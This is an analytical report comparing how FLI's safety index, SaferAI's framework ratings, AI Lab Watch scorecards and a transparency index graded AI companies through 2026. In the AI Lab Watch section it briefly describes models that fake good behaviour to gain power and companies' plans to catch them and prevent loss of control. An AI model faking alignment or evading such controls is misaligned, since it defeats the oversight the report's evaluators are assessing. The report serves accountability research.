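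The Risk Assessment grades also moved together. Six of the seven companies in both 2025 editions received a higher grade in December than in July, and six of eight received a lower one in July 2026. The drop may reflect less thorough testing of the newest models, since the domain covers only current flagship models. But FLI says the leaders have "maintained" their documented evaluation processes, so a change in the panel or in reviewers' expectations seems at least as likely.

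Anthropic's grade in Current Harms fell from B- to C+ in December 2025. It had been the only company in the index that did not train on users' conversations by default, and FLI says its change to that policy in August 2025 contributed to the lower score. Anthropic returned to a B- in 2026. Reviewers credited its benchmark results and its limits on domestic surveillance but criticised its military work.

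OpenAI's grade in that domain has varied the most, going from D+ to B to C- to C. The drop from B to C- in December 2025 was at least 1.23 points, the largest fall by any of the leaders in a single domain. FLI had just replaced two of its tests of how well models resist attack with other benchmarks. It also urged OpenAI to do more to prevent psychosis and suicide among users and to be less adversarial toward alleged victims. The published comments don't show how much of the drop came from the new benchmarks and how much from the criticism. Google DeepMind's grade has moved only from C+ to C over the whole period.

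One of the more concrete improvements was in Governance & Accountability. In July 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the index with a public whistleblowing policy, released after press reports about its restrictive non-disparagement clauses. Anthropic promised to publish its own and had done so by the Summer 2026 edition, in which its grade rose from B- to B. Google DeepMind's grade stayed at C-.

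In 2026, reviewers found that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's whistleblowing records did not match their published policies, and OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C. Even the leading companies scored at or near zero on standards for investigating reports and checking that their whistleblowing systems work.

No company has scored above a D+ in Existential Safety in any of the four editions. Anthropic has the same D+ as in December 2024, Google DeepMind has the same D, and OpenAI has risen from a D- to a D+, with an F in between in July 2025. Every other company has received an F every time. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), an article in Fortune about the Winter 2025 edition, put the poor grades of Meta, DeepSeek and xAI in its headline.

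According to FLI's 2026 report, even the three leaders have "no explicit safety strategy" for controlling much more capable AI. They outscore the rest only because of their technical research and support for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan sensible but entirely inadequate. Another objected to relying on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because detecting a problem does not prevent it. The domain has a large effect on the overall grades. Without it, Anthropic's average in December 2025 would have been 2.96, a B-, instead of 2.67.

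### Why Meta rose

Meta gained 0.22 points in July 2026 and moved from sixth place to fourth. It would have come fourth even if its score had stayed at 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai, which had been just above it, both fell.

The points are more informative. Meta's grades improved in four domains:

| Domain | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D | D+ |
| Current Harms | D+ | D- |
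| Safety Frameworks | D+ | C- |
| Existential Safety | F | F |
| Governance & Accountability | D | D+ |
| Information Sharing | D- | D+ |

FLI's reviewers found that Meta had carried out more internal and external evaluations, though none on whether its models manipulate people. They praised the threat modelling in its updated safety framework, and FLI noted that the company's bug bounties cover catastrophic risks. Reviewers also noted that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had changed after a leadership reshuffle and that it had begun to engage with those risks, but it still got an F for Existential Safety.

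Some of the gain probably comes from disclosure. Meta answered FLI's survey for the first time, as FLI had recommended in December. FLI counts answering as an indicator in Information Sharing, where Meta's letter grade rose the most. Meta's answers to the survey's questions on whistleblowing may also have helped its governance grade.

Reviewers considered Meta's framework inadequate on chemical and biological risks, criticised its undisclosed thresholds, and noted that it gives the board no power over deployment decisions. They said that Meta actively enforces a non-disparagement agreement and has suppressed dissent in other ways, undermining an otherwise reasonable whistleblowing policy. Meta's grade for Current Harms fell to D-. One reviewer called the company notorious for problems with children's safety, citing a jury finding of $375 million, and pointed to incidents with sexualised companion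 chatbots.

### Why xAI fell

xAI lost 0.52 points and dropped from fourth place to seventh. FLI lists no progress by the company in its online edition. Its grades fell in four domains and stayed at F in the other two:

| Domain | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D | D- |
| Current Harms | F | F |
| Safety Frameworks | D+ | D |
| Existential Safety | F | F |
| Governance & Accountability | D | F |
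| Information Sharing | C | D |

In Risk Assessment, one reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing. The company had published no data on whether its models could automate AI research, and its testers had made only weak attempts to draw out the models' capabilities. In December, FLI had credited xAI with formalising its safety framework and including some numerical thresholds. The 2026 reviewers objected that the framework does not name anyone with the authority to act when a model crosses a threshold, or create a body to advise, audit or oversee the company. They concluded that the thresholds were effectively non-binding.

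The most disturbing evidence was in the Current Harms domain. Reviewers cited reports of mass generation of child sexual abuse material and of people using Grok, xAI's model, to create nude images of others, including minors. But xAI already had an F there, with a score of 0.57, so even a fall to zero would have lowered its overall score by less than 0.10.

Based on the published scores, xAI lost at most 0.48 points in Risk Assessment and 0.50 in Safety Frameworks, and each domain counts for only a sixth of the overall score. Together with Current Harms, these two domains explain at most about half of the fall in xAI's overall score. The rest must come from Governance & Accountability, Information Sharing and Existential Safety.

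FLI gives less explanation for those domains. Reviewers said that xAI was silent on most policy questions apart from Elon Musk's personal support for an earlier California safety bill, and that Musk's statements about safety did not match the company's actions. In Existential Safety, FLI found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI fell from D to F in governance, but FLI's summary of the reviewers' comments on that domain doesn't mention the company.

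xAI also failed to answer FLI's survey for the first time, so the panel had less evidence about the company than in December. Some of the fall may therefore reflect weaker disclosure, although the reviewers' criticisms of xAI's testing and of Grok's outputs concern real problems with its conduct.

### How FLI reads the trend

FLI has described the trend more gloomily with each edition. In July 2025 its summary reported "modest progress by some companies in certain domains" and a striking lack of commitment in many others. Five of the six original companies had gained between 0.21 and 0.78 points, which is more than modest on a scale that ends at 4.3, but FLI was right to be cautious because it had changed so many indicators. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), FLI's press release for the edition, has a title that could mislead, because Google DeepMind's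 score had risen even though it had fallen behind in rank.

FLI's press release for the Winter 2025 edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), said that the top performers were widening the gap. The gap between third and fourth place did grow, from 0.53 to 0.91 points, but the four lower-scoring companies graded in both 2025 editions gained 0.28 points on average, compared with 0.19 for the top three. The full report, by contrast, suggested that recent steps by some of the lower-scoring companies could help close the gap in the next edition. Only Meta did so, while xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud fell further behind.

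In July 2026, FLI reported that its panel thought companies had failed to keep pace with their models' growing capabilities and were moving backward in several respects. Seven of the eight companies with an earlier score lost points, but the three leaders' overall scores barely changed, falling by a combined 0.11 points.

FLI's reviewers are supposed to use fixed standards, but they may expect more testing and stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. If so, a company could improve its safety practices and still receive the same grade, because the panel's expectations had risen about as fast.

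The retreat that FLI and Axios emphasised in 2026 was from specific promises, above all the promise to pause. But of the four companies that FLI says weakened or abandoned that promise, only Google DeepMind received a lower grade for Safety Frameworks. OpenAI's grade stayed the same, and Anthropic's and Meta's rose. Credit for more detailed risk analysis may have outweighed the weaker promises to pause.

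## SaferAI's ratings of published safety frameworks

SaferAI rates what companies commit to in their safety frameworks, using criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It publishes the weight of each criterion, and a commitment to pause currently makes up 3.25 percent of a company's total score. FLI sets no weight for pause commitments, so outsiders can't calculate how much abandoning one would lower a company's rating.

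### The first method

Nuclear engineers estimate how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do. SaferAI wants AI companies to make similar estimates for their models. In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post explaining its first ratings, SaferAI says that making these estimates pushed nuclear experts to publish their methods and improve them under outside scrutiny, even though the early estimates may have been poor.

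Such estimates are most useful when a company has also decided how much risk it will accept, which risk managers call its risk tolerance. For example, a company might decide to keep the chance that its models cause more than $500 million in damage below 1 percent per year. SaferAI argues that companies already choose a tolerance, without stating it, whenever they set a capability threshold. Suppose one person thinks a company's safeguards are too weak because its model could help cause a million deaths, while another puts the chance of that at 5 percent and finds it acceptable. Further testing won't settle their argument, because they disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

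In October 2024, SaferAI scored companies on three dimensions:

- risk identification, or how a company finds the ways its models could cause harm
- risk tolerance and analysis, or how it sets a limit on risk and turns that limit into capability thresholds and safeguard targets
- risk mitigation, or which safeguards it plans and what evidence it has that they will work

The scales ran from 0 (non-existent risk management) to 5 (strong risk management). SaferAI's post gives no weights for the dimensions. SaferAI says it left out governance because a company's internal structure influences all the other dimensions, so scoring it separately might count the same strength twice.

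SaferAI used all of a company's public documents as evidence for these first ratings, including research papers and model cards.

### The current method

By July 2025, SaferAI had replaced this method. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes an assessment of companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, with scores from 0 to 100 percent. Stelling and colleagues set out a method with the same number of criteria in the December 2025 paper. It has four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

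| Dimension | Parts and their weights within the dimension |
|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks 40%, unknown risks 20%, risk modelling 40% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a risk tolerance 35%, putting it into operation 65% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards 50%, continuous monitoring 50% |
| Risk governance | Decision-making 25%, advice and challenge 20%, audit 20%, oversight 20%, culture 10%, transparency 5% |

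Risk modelling means working out, step by step, how a model could lead to a particular harm. To apply a risk tolerance, a company needs measurable warning signs, such as a test result that shows a dangerous ability. It then needs a matching target for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. If it can't meet the target, it should pause.

SaferAI scores each criterion against its own checklist, at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. A company gets 0 if its framework does not mention the subject, 50 if it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 if it meets the highest possible standard. Firm commitments such as "we will" score higher than discretionary ones such as "we may consider".

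In SaferAI's ratings, outside verification can sometimes make up for a lack of written detail. For both security measures and safeguards against misuse, SaferAI scores how well a company's framework defines and justifies the measures, separately scores how well outsiders verify them, and uses the higher score. So far, outside verification has not raised any company's score this way.

One researcher made the initial judgements for governance and another for the remaining dimensions, and two more reviewed all 780 scores (65 criteria for each of twelve companies). SaferAI publishes its reasons for each score, with quotations from the frameworks, so a company or an outsider can dispute a single judgement, which FLI's confidential domain grades don't allow.

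Publishing the scores and weights also lets readers find mistakes. Meta's scores for warning signs are 50, 0 and 25 percent, with weights of 45, 45 and 10 percent. The weighted average is 25 percent, but the paper prints 33. Correcting this would lower Meta's total by about 0.4 points. Several other companies have similar discrepancies in the same row.

### From Meta's framework to its total score

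One criterion is whether a framework describes a risk tolerance for every type of risk, at least in words. Meta's framework lists outcomes the company must strive to prevent, including "widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations via scaled long-form fraud and scams". SaferAI gave Meta 75 percent, the highest score on this criterion.

Meta did much worse on two related criteria. It got 10 percent for attaching probabilities to its tolerance, and only because it had expressed a hope that sharing its approach would encourage research on quantifying risk. It got 0 for stating a tolerance entirely in numbers. SaferAI gives these three criteria equal weight and then combines the result with other scores:

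| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance defined | 33% × (75 + 10 + 0) | 28% |
| Setting a risk tolerance | 80% × 28 + 20% × 0 | 22% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 35% × 22 + 65% × 29 | 27% |
| Overall score | 25% × (23 + 27 + 20 + 15) | 21% |

The zero in the second row is Meta's score for how it set its tolerance, such as by consulting the public or regulators. The 29 in the third row is its score for putting the tolerance into operation, and the last row adds its scores for the other three dimensions.

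The criterion on describing a risk tolerance in words carries about 2.3 percent of the total weight. Meta scored 75 percent on it, which contributed 1.7 of the company's 21 points. Google DeepMind scored 10 percent because it referred to a heightened risk of "severe harm" without defining the term. With Meta's score on this criterion, Google DeepMind would have gained about 1.5 points and probably finished ahead of Meta.

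### Scores since October 2024

SaferAI's first ratings covered six companies. Chow reported that Anthropic came first with 2.2 out of 5 and that Mistral AI was among the three companies with "very weak" risk management. xAI came last with 0 because it had published barely anything on the subject, according to SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos. The other five companies appear in all three editions:

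| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2 out of 5 (moderate) | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | Weak | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | Very weak | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Weak | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 0 out of 5 (very weak) | 18% | 16% |

Between July and December 2025, the five companies' average score fell from 25.6 to 24.8 percent, and no company gained a point. The losses are too small to mean much. According to Stelling and colleagues, only xAI and Google DeepMind updated their frameworks during the analysis. Anthropic and Meta still lost a point each, so the researchers' rechecking or rounding can apparently move a score by that much, and xAI's two-point loss is barely larger.

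The December paper added seven companies:

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
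| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, finished third. The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, so the high score is weak evidence that G42 independently reached SaferAI's view of good practice.

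Some scores within the dimensions vary widely. Amazon got 74 percent for its security measures, which its framework describes over nearly three pages, including the encryption standards. xAI got 0 because it wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Anthropic got 100 percent for how often it promises to test its models, while seven companies got 10 percent or less.

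Every company did badly in other areas. None scored above 10 percent on searching for unknown kinds of risk, and the median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6 percent. All twelve scored 0 on commitments not to interfere with outside testers' findings.

SaferAI also calculated the score for an imaginary framework that combined the best provision any of the twelve had for each criterion. The body of the paper puts this "peer ceiling" at 54 percent, three times the median score of 18 percent. The abstract gives 51 percent, apparently because it uses the best single company's score for risk analysis, 28 percent, instead of the 39 percent from the full calculation.

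The ceiling was highest for governance, at 75 percent, although the median company scored only 20 percent. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies could adopt these fairly easily. Even the ceiling was low for risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this could be because the necessary methods don't exist yet.

According to FLI, SaferAI made another update in July 2026, but this alone doesn't show that any company's score changed. The paper's scores for Anthropic are based on the May 2025 version of its framework, so they don't reflect the February 2026 version, in which Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally.

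### Whether Anthropic and Google DeepMind declined

SaferAI gave Anthropic 2.2 out of 5 in October 2024, equivalent to 44 percent, and 35 percent in July 2025, which looks like a drop of 9 percentage points. Google DeepMind's score also fell.

Campos gave a reason for each company. Anthropic had changed its framework days before releasing its Claude 4 models in May 2025, removing a commitment to tackle insider threats before it released models that capable. He said Google DeepMind made few solid commitments in its policies and had released Gemini 2.5 without sharing safety information. SaferAI also acknowledged that some of the differences arose because its method had become more detailed.

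The change in method probably matters most. In the December paper, the criteria on security measures and security targets carry about 6 percent of the total weight. Even if Anthropic had lost every point on those criteria because of its new policy on insiders, its score could not have fallen by 9 points. Campos's first reason for Google DeepMind's score explains why it was low, but not necessarily why it fell. A company with vague policies and good research could do reasonably well when SaferAI read everything the company published, and worse once only the policies counted. The release of Gemini 2.5 shouldn't affect a score based on the text of a framework.

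The new governance dimension raised Anthropic's average in December 2025, so it does not explain the company's fall. Governance was Anthropic's best dimension, and the other three averaged only 29 percent. Google DeepMind scored worst on governance, and without it would have averaged about 23 percent instead of 20.

Leaving out research papers and model cards may have lowered the scores of both companies, which publish a lot of safety research. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 paper, but got 0 for looking for unknown risks because its framework doesn't commit to doing so. A score of 50 percent for Anthropic's internal efforts would have raised its total by almost 2 points.

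The tops of the scales also differ, since a 5 meant strong risk management and 100 percent means the highest possible standard. SaferAI's first ratings did not cover a recent update to Anthropic's framework, so the comparison skips a version. The lower totals are therefore not good evidence that either company's risk management had declined. Anthropic's change on insider threats is still evidence of a weaker commitment, but readers can see that from the policy itself. xAI's rise from 0 to 18 percent is easier to interpret, because zero means absence on both scales and xAI published a framework between the two ratings.

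SaferAI could score the 2024 frameworks against the 65 criteria to separate changes in companies' practices from changes in its rating method. Stelling and colleagues report no such scores, but they mention that an early version of OpenAI's framework had a team or "workstream" for identifying new categories of risk, a subject on which OpenAI now scores 0.

SaferAI rescored xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks when the companies revised them in 2025, using the same criteria for both versions. It reports which scores fell but not by how much. xAI lost points for outside verification, responses to incidents and sharing information with other bodies. Google DeepMind lost points on several criteria, including its risk tolerance and its monitoring of whether safeguards still work, but its published total was 20 percent both times. Improvements elsewhere may have made up the difference, since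 its revised framework added the risk that models manipulate people. This rescoring is much better evidence of weaker commitments than the comparison with 2024, although it is hard to judge how much weaker they became without the size of each drop.

### Wording and practice

A company can raise its score by writing a better document. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may overrate companies that write detailed commitments and ignore them, and underrate companies that do good work but describe it briefly. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing test results. They gave the framework 75 percent for reporting risks publicly, which tied for the highest score. In the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers also saw a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their practices.

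On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The companies that scored highest on these criteria may have good ideas that the leaders should copy. But companies with less capable models may also find it easier to promise expensive safeguards, if they do not expect to build a model that needs them any time soon.

Another objection is that SaferAI penalises sensible flexibility. Nobody knows exactly which safeguards future models will need, and a rigid promise could commit a company to the wrong one. The choice of benchmark is also debatable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI, and the practices it describes often don't match established risk management. Its co-authors include Henry Papadatos, who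 also worked on SaferAI's paper. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, so a low score doesn't show that a company has failed to do something its rivals have worked out.

SaferAI scores frameworks because a framework formally commits a company to continuing the practices it describes, while a company that describes a test in a research paper may never run it again. Scoring only frameworks also reduces the advantage of large companies that publish more, and avoids comparing model cards, which vary in detail even for models from the same company.

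They also argue that companies should make these commitments publicly. A detailed promise may expose a company to legal liability, but they see that as part of what makes the company accountable. If regulators and the public know what a company has promised, they can object before a dangerous model exists. Lawmakers increasingly rely on frameworks to hold companies accountable. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice must submit theirs to the EU's AI Office.

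I find this case persuasive for judging which commitments outsiders could hold a company to, but much less so for judging how safe its models are.

 

SaferAI checks whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could define a capability threshold clearly but set it so high that a dangerous model would never reach it.

The weights also let a company make up for a weaker pause commitment with gains elsewhere. Anthropic's May 2025 framework scored 50 percent on pausing, which added about 1.6 points to its total score. If the company lost all of those points but committed to a first-rate internal audit function, the audit commitment would add almost 1.9 points, and the total would rise slightly.

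## AI Lab Watch and its two scorecards

AI Lab Watch scored companies on how many useful safety measures they had taken. Zach Stein-Perlman launched it on April 30, 2024, replaced its scorecard with a new one in May 2025, and stopped maintaining the site that September. The two scorecards differ too much to show whether companies improved, but the second describes in detail what Stein-Perlman, a close observer, thought companies were failing to do.

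*Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) described the project as unfunded and unaffiliated with any organisation. This kept it independent of the companies, but it also meant that one person chose the indicators, judged the evidence and set the weights. Stein-Perlman had hoped to attract public attention but concluded shortly before the launch that he wouldn't. He expected someone else to publish a rating backed by a credible organisation and recognised experts, which is roughly what FLI did that December.

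### From a list of actions to a percentage

Stein-Perlman began with a list of actions that companies could take to make their AI safer. He scored each company on each action, using public information about what the company was doing. He then grouped the actions into categories, and weighted the actions and categories by how important they currently were for safety and how much they revealed about a company.

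The second scorecard has seven categories. AI Lab Watch (2025) gave these scores as of July 13, 2025, all in percent:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27 | 44 | 29 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Boosting safety research | 14 | 68 | 56 | 37 | 28 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
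| Misuse prevention | 12 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sharing information on risks | 8 | 35 | 13 | 32 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Planning | 6 | 14 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Overall | 100 | 27 | 21 | 17 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The overall score is a weighted average. For Anthropic, the calculation is:

27% × 44 + 21% × 3 + 14% × 68 + 12% × 12 + 12% × 3 + 8% × 35 + 6% × 14 = 27.47

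Risk assessment contributes 11.9 of those points and safety research another 9.5, so these two categories make up more than three quarters of Anthropic's total. They also make up more than three quarters of OpenAI's total and almost three quarters of Google DeepMind's. Companies earn much of this credit by publishing test results and research.

The companies did far worse on preparing for dangers from more capable models. Scheming risk prevention covers plans for catching models that fake good behaviour to gain power, and for using such models safely inside the company. Extreme security means that, by the time AI greatly speeds up research, a company can protect its model weights and code even from top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. These two categories carry a third of the total weight, but no company scored above 8 percent in either. Without them, Anthropic's overall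 score would have been about 40 percent. A low total therefore partly reflects Stein-Perlman's view that companies should already be preparing for these dangers.

His reliance on public information also made some subjects hard to score. Several readers of the first scorecard said Google had better security than OpenAI or Anthropic. Stein-Perlman shared that impression but said he couldn't find objective criteria that would capture it from public evidence. He also sent the companies questions and got almost no replies, according to *Questions for labs*.

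Stein-Perlman also had to interpret companies' promises. One reader thought the scorecard should reward OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its computing power to a team working on the control of much more capable AI. Stein-Perlman replied that the pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Because companies' use of computing power was growing so fast, the pledged amount could be quite a small share of OpenAI's total by 2027.

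The scorecard was never mainly a measure of commitments, which Stein-Perlman listed on a separate page of AI Lab Watch unconnected to the scores.

### How far the two scorecards can be compared

In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) said he had redone the content from scratch. The new weights and totals replaced the old ones on the site. The 2024 version rated Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and the 2025 version added xAI and DeepSeek.

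Some of the old categories have a rough counterpart in the new scorecard:

| 2024 category | Closest 2025 category | 2025 weight | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Risk assessment | 27% | The 2024 version also had an indicator for promising to assess risks |
| Security | Preparation for extreme security | 12% | The 2025 version concerns future attacks by the most capable hackers |
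| Deployment | Misuse prevention | 12% | The 2024 version favoured keeping model weights private; the 2025 version concerns misuse of models that users reach through the company's servers |
| Scalable alignment, alignment program | Boosting safety research | 14% | The 2025 version also rewards helping outside researchers |
| Training | None | | |
| Internal governance | None | | |

The first scorecard's internal governance category covered whistleblowing policies and non-disparagement agreements. No category in the second clearly rewarded a company that had since improved its treatment of whistleblowers.

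Risk assessment is the only category similar enough in the two scorecards to compare, even cautiously. In 2024 a reader complained that Microsoft scored only 1 percent for risk assessment, although it had accepted the White House commitments, which include testing for dangers. In July 2025 Microsoft again scored 1 percent.

The two scores don't establish that Microsoft made no progress that year. Microsoft had published a safety framework in the meantime, and the new category rewarded companies for running tests and experiments to find out whether their models were dangerous. Microsoft could have made a more detailed promise while still showing almost no results, or it could have improved slightly and lost the gain to stricter scoring. Both explanations fit the scores, which show only that Stein-Perlman still rated Microsoft poorly.

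Rankings are no easier to interpret. Anthropic and OpenAI ranked highest in 2024, but by July 2025 Google DeepMind had passed OpenAI. OpenAI had disbanded the team it had promised the computing power, which is a real change in practice. But Google DeepMind's lead came partly from its scores for planning and preventing scheming, and Stein-Perlman had rewritten the indicators, so the new method may also have contributed.

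Changing the weights alone can also move a score by several points. Stein-Perlman gave preventing scheming a weight of 21 percent and safety research a weight of 14 percent. If he had swapped the two, Anthropic's total would have been 32 percent instead of 27. He set the weights by what mattered "currently", so he would have had good reason to keep changing them.

There are only a few scores from after July 2025. A December 2025 paper by Stelling and colleagues quotes AI Lab Watch totals of 20 percent for Google DeepMind and 5 percent for Meta. If both come from the second scorecard, Meta's score had not changed and Google DeepMind's had fallen by one percentage point, which is too little to mean much.

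### The argument over the percentages

Stein-Perlman wrote on AI Lab Watch that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers" and that the weights and individual scores were largely judgement calls. When he announced the second scorecard, he said he mostly saw it as a collection of information.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why, in that case, the site displayed so many numbers. Stein-Perlman answered that the numbers were much better than nothing or any existing substitute and conveyed real information that a more conservative presentation would lose. Oliver Habryka, who had worked on the site's design, added that the numbers helped readers find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose.

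Another reader, Anders Lindström, called it silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what 100, 50 or 37 percent would mean. Nobody in that discussion answered him. Presumably 100 percent would mean that a company had done everything on Stein-Perlman's list, but 50 percent could describe many different companies, such as one that tests its models thoroughly but has poor security, or one that does the reverse.

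The weights affect the ranking less than this objection suggests. If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic would have scored 26 percent, Google DeepMind 20 and OpenAI 15, with none of the others above 5. The weights therefore don't explain the gap between the top three and the rest. The gap could still come from the category scores, where Stein-Perlman's judgement mattered most, and from differences in what the companies disclose.

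Stein-Perlman also writes verdicts, which let him express judgments that he couldn't convey with a percentage. For instance, in his newsletter, *AI Lab Watch*, he called OpenAI's rewritten Preparedness Framework of April 2025 clearly better but still "totally inadequate".

### AI Safety Claims

Stein-Perlman announced a companion website, AI Safety Claims, on the same day as the second scorecard. It examined the narrower question of whether companies' own test results supported their conclusions that their models were safe. He wrote in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) that he knew of almost no other analysis of this kind.

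*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually failed to explain why their evaluation results, which often looked strong, meant that a model was not dangerous.

In its report on o3, OpenAI said the model could not yet meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, though it was close. The company reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On the first, o3 did so well that OpenAI considered the test nearly too easy to be useful, and on the other three it matched or beat human experts. OpenAI did not explain how it got from these results to its conclusion, or what result would have changed its mind.

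Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results on chemical and biological risks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its level of concern for biological weapons, but mostly did not explain what its thresholds meant or which tests led to that conclusion.

Stein-Perlman also argued that companies underestimated their models because they did not draw out the models' full abilities. Meta had tested its models' hacking skills without letting them use tools or reason step by step. When other researchers allowed both, the score on one test rose from 5 to 100 percent. The model was not dangerous, but Meta's tests could not have established that.

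The number of attempts can matter almost as much. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for its Claude 3.6 Sonnet on a set of research engineering tasks, but METR had measured 0.51 for the same model. Anthropic said the two scores were not directly comparable. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic had drawn out less of the model's ability, but conceded that there might be a good reason for the difference.

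One reader thought his standard was too strict. The reader argued that current tests don't require long-term memory or learning on the job, so a model can do well on them and still be much less useful in practice. High thresholds might therefore be reasonable. This is a fair defence of the thresholds, but companies should still explain them.

These findings make the risk assessment scores weaker evidence that safety practices had deepened. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest in the category, at 44 and 32 percent, but outsiders could not follow either company's reasoning from its test results to the conclusion that its models were safe. Stein-Perlman also thought the companies were not improving. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it said that one set of biology questions had become too easy for the results to rule out danger. In its Claude 4 report, it did not repeat or mention that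 warning, and said only that its models were below the threshold.

### What stopped in September 2025

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) described how, by the summer of 2025, companies were moving from claiming that their models lacked dangerous abilities to claiming that their safeguards would prevent misuse. Outsiders then had to judge whether filters would work and whether thieves could steal the model weights.

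Stein-Perlman found Google DeepMind's claim about its security credible, although the company gave no evidence for it, but he thought that level of security was inadequate for current models. xAI claimed that a motivated attacker without government backing could not steal its critical model information, which he considered very implausible. SaferAI gave xAI's security measures a 0 because they were vaguely worded, whereas Stein-Perlman judged whether xAI's claim was true.

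He had planned to extend AI Safety Claims to cover safeguards, and he published that analysis on August 27, 2025. He stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch the following month, and the newsletter stopped too. In June 2026, Reletter's newsletter directory entry, *AI Lab Watch*, still described it as active and weekly, although the latest issue was nine months old.

The second scorecard therefore covers less than four months. It has no scores from after Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026 or from the period when xAI's FLI grade fell to an F. FLI has continued to use the site's tracking of safety research, but nobody has updated the scores.

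A 2026 edition would have been especially useful for risk assessment, where FLI's lower grades for Anthropic and OpenAI that July are hard to interpret. Stein-Perlman could have scored the newer models against his 2025 indicators and rescored the 2025 evidence to check whether his own standards had shifted. Another researcher could still apply his indicators to the newer models, but so many of the scores were judgement calls that a difference of a few points might only mean that the two researchers disagreed.

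## Transparency and pledge scores that reach back to 2023

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the only one of the four ratings with a 2023 edition, so it can show how disclosure has changed since then, but its method changed before each later edition. A separate study scored how fully companies had kept the White House commitments of 2023. It deals more directly with promises, but it scored companies only once.

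### A hundred yes-or-no questions

A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The index scores each developer on its flagship model, using 100 indicators. Each indicator is a yes-or-no question about whether the developer has disclosed a particular piece of information. Each yes earns one point, so scores run from 0 to 100.

In the first two editions, 32 indicators covered the data, labour and computing power that went into the model. Another 33 covered the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards, and 35 covered how people use it and under what rules. For example, one indicator covers what the developer pays the workers who prepare its training data, and another covers whether outsiders have evaluated the model's risks.

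Two researchers score every indicator independently and then discuss their disagreements. They agreed on about 85 percent of the scores in the first two editions and 89 percent in the third. Developers can contest their scores before publication.

A yes shows only that the company has provided the information, and the information may not be reassuring. OpenAI, for example, gained one point between 2023 and 2024. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the only change in OpenAI's disclosures was an explanation that it had withdrawn a tool for recognising AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate, which implied that it could not detect text from GPT-4.

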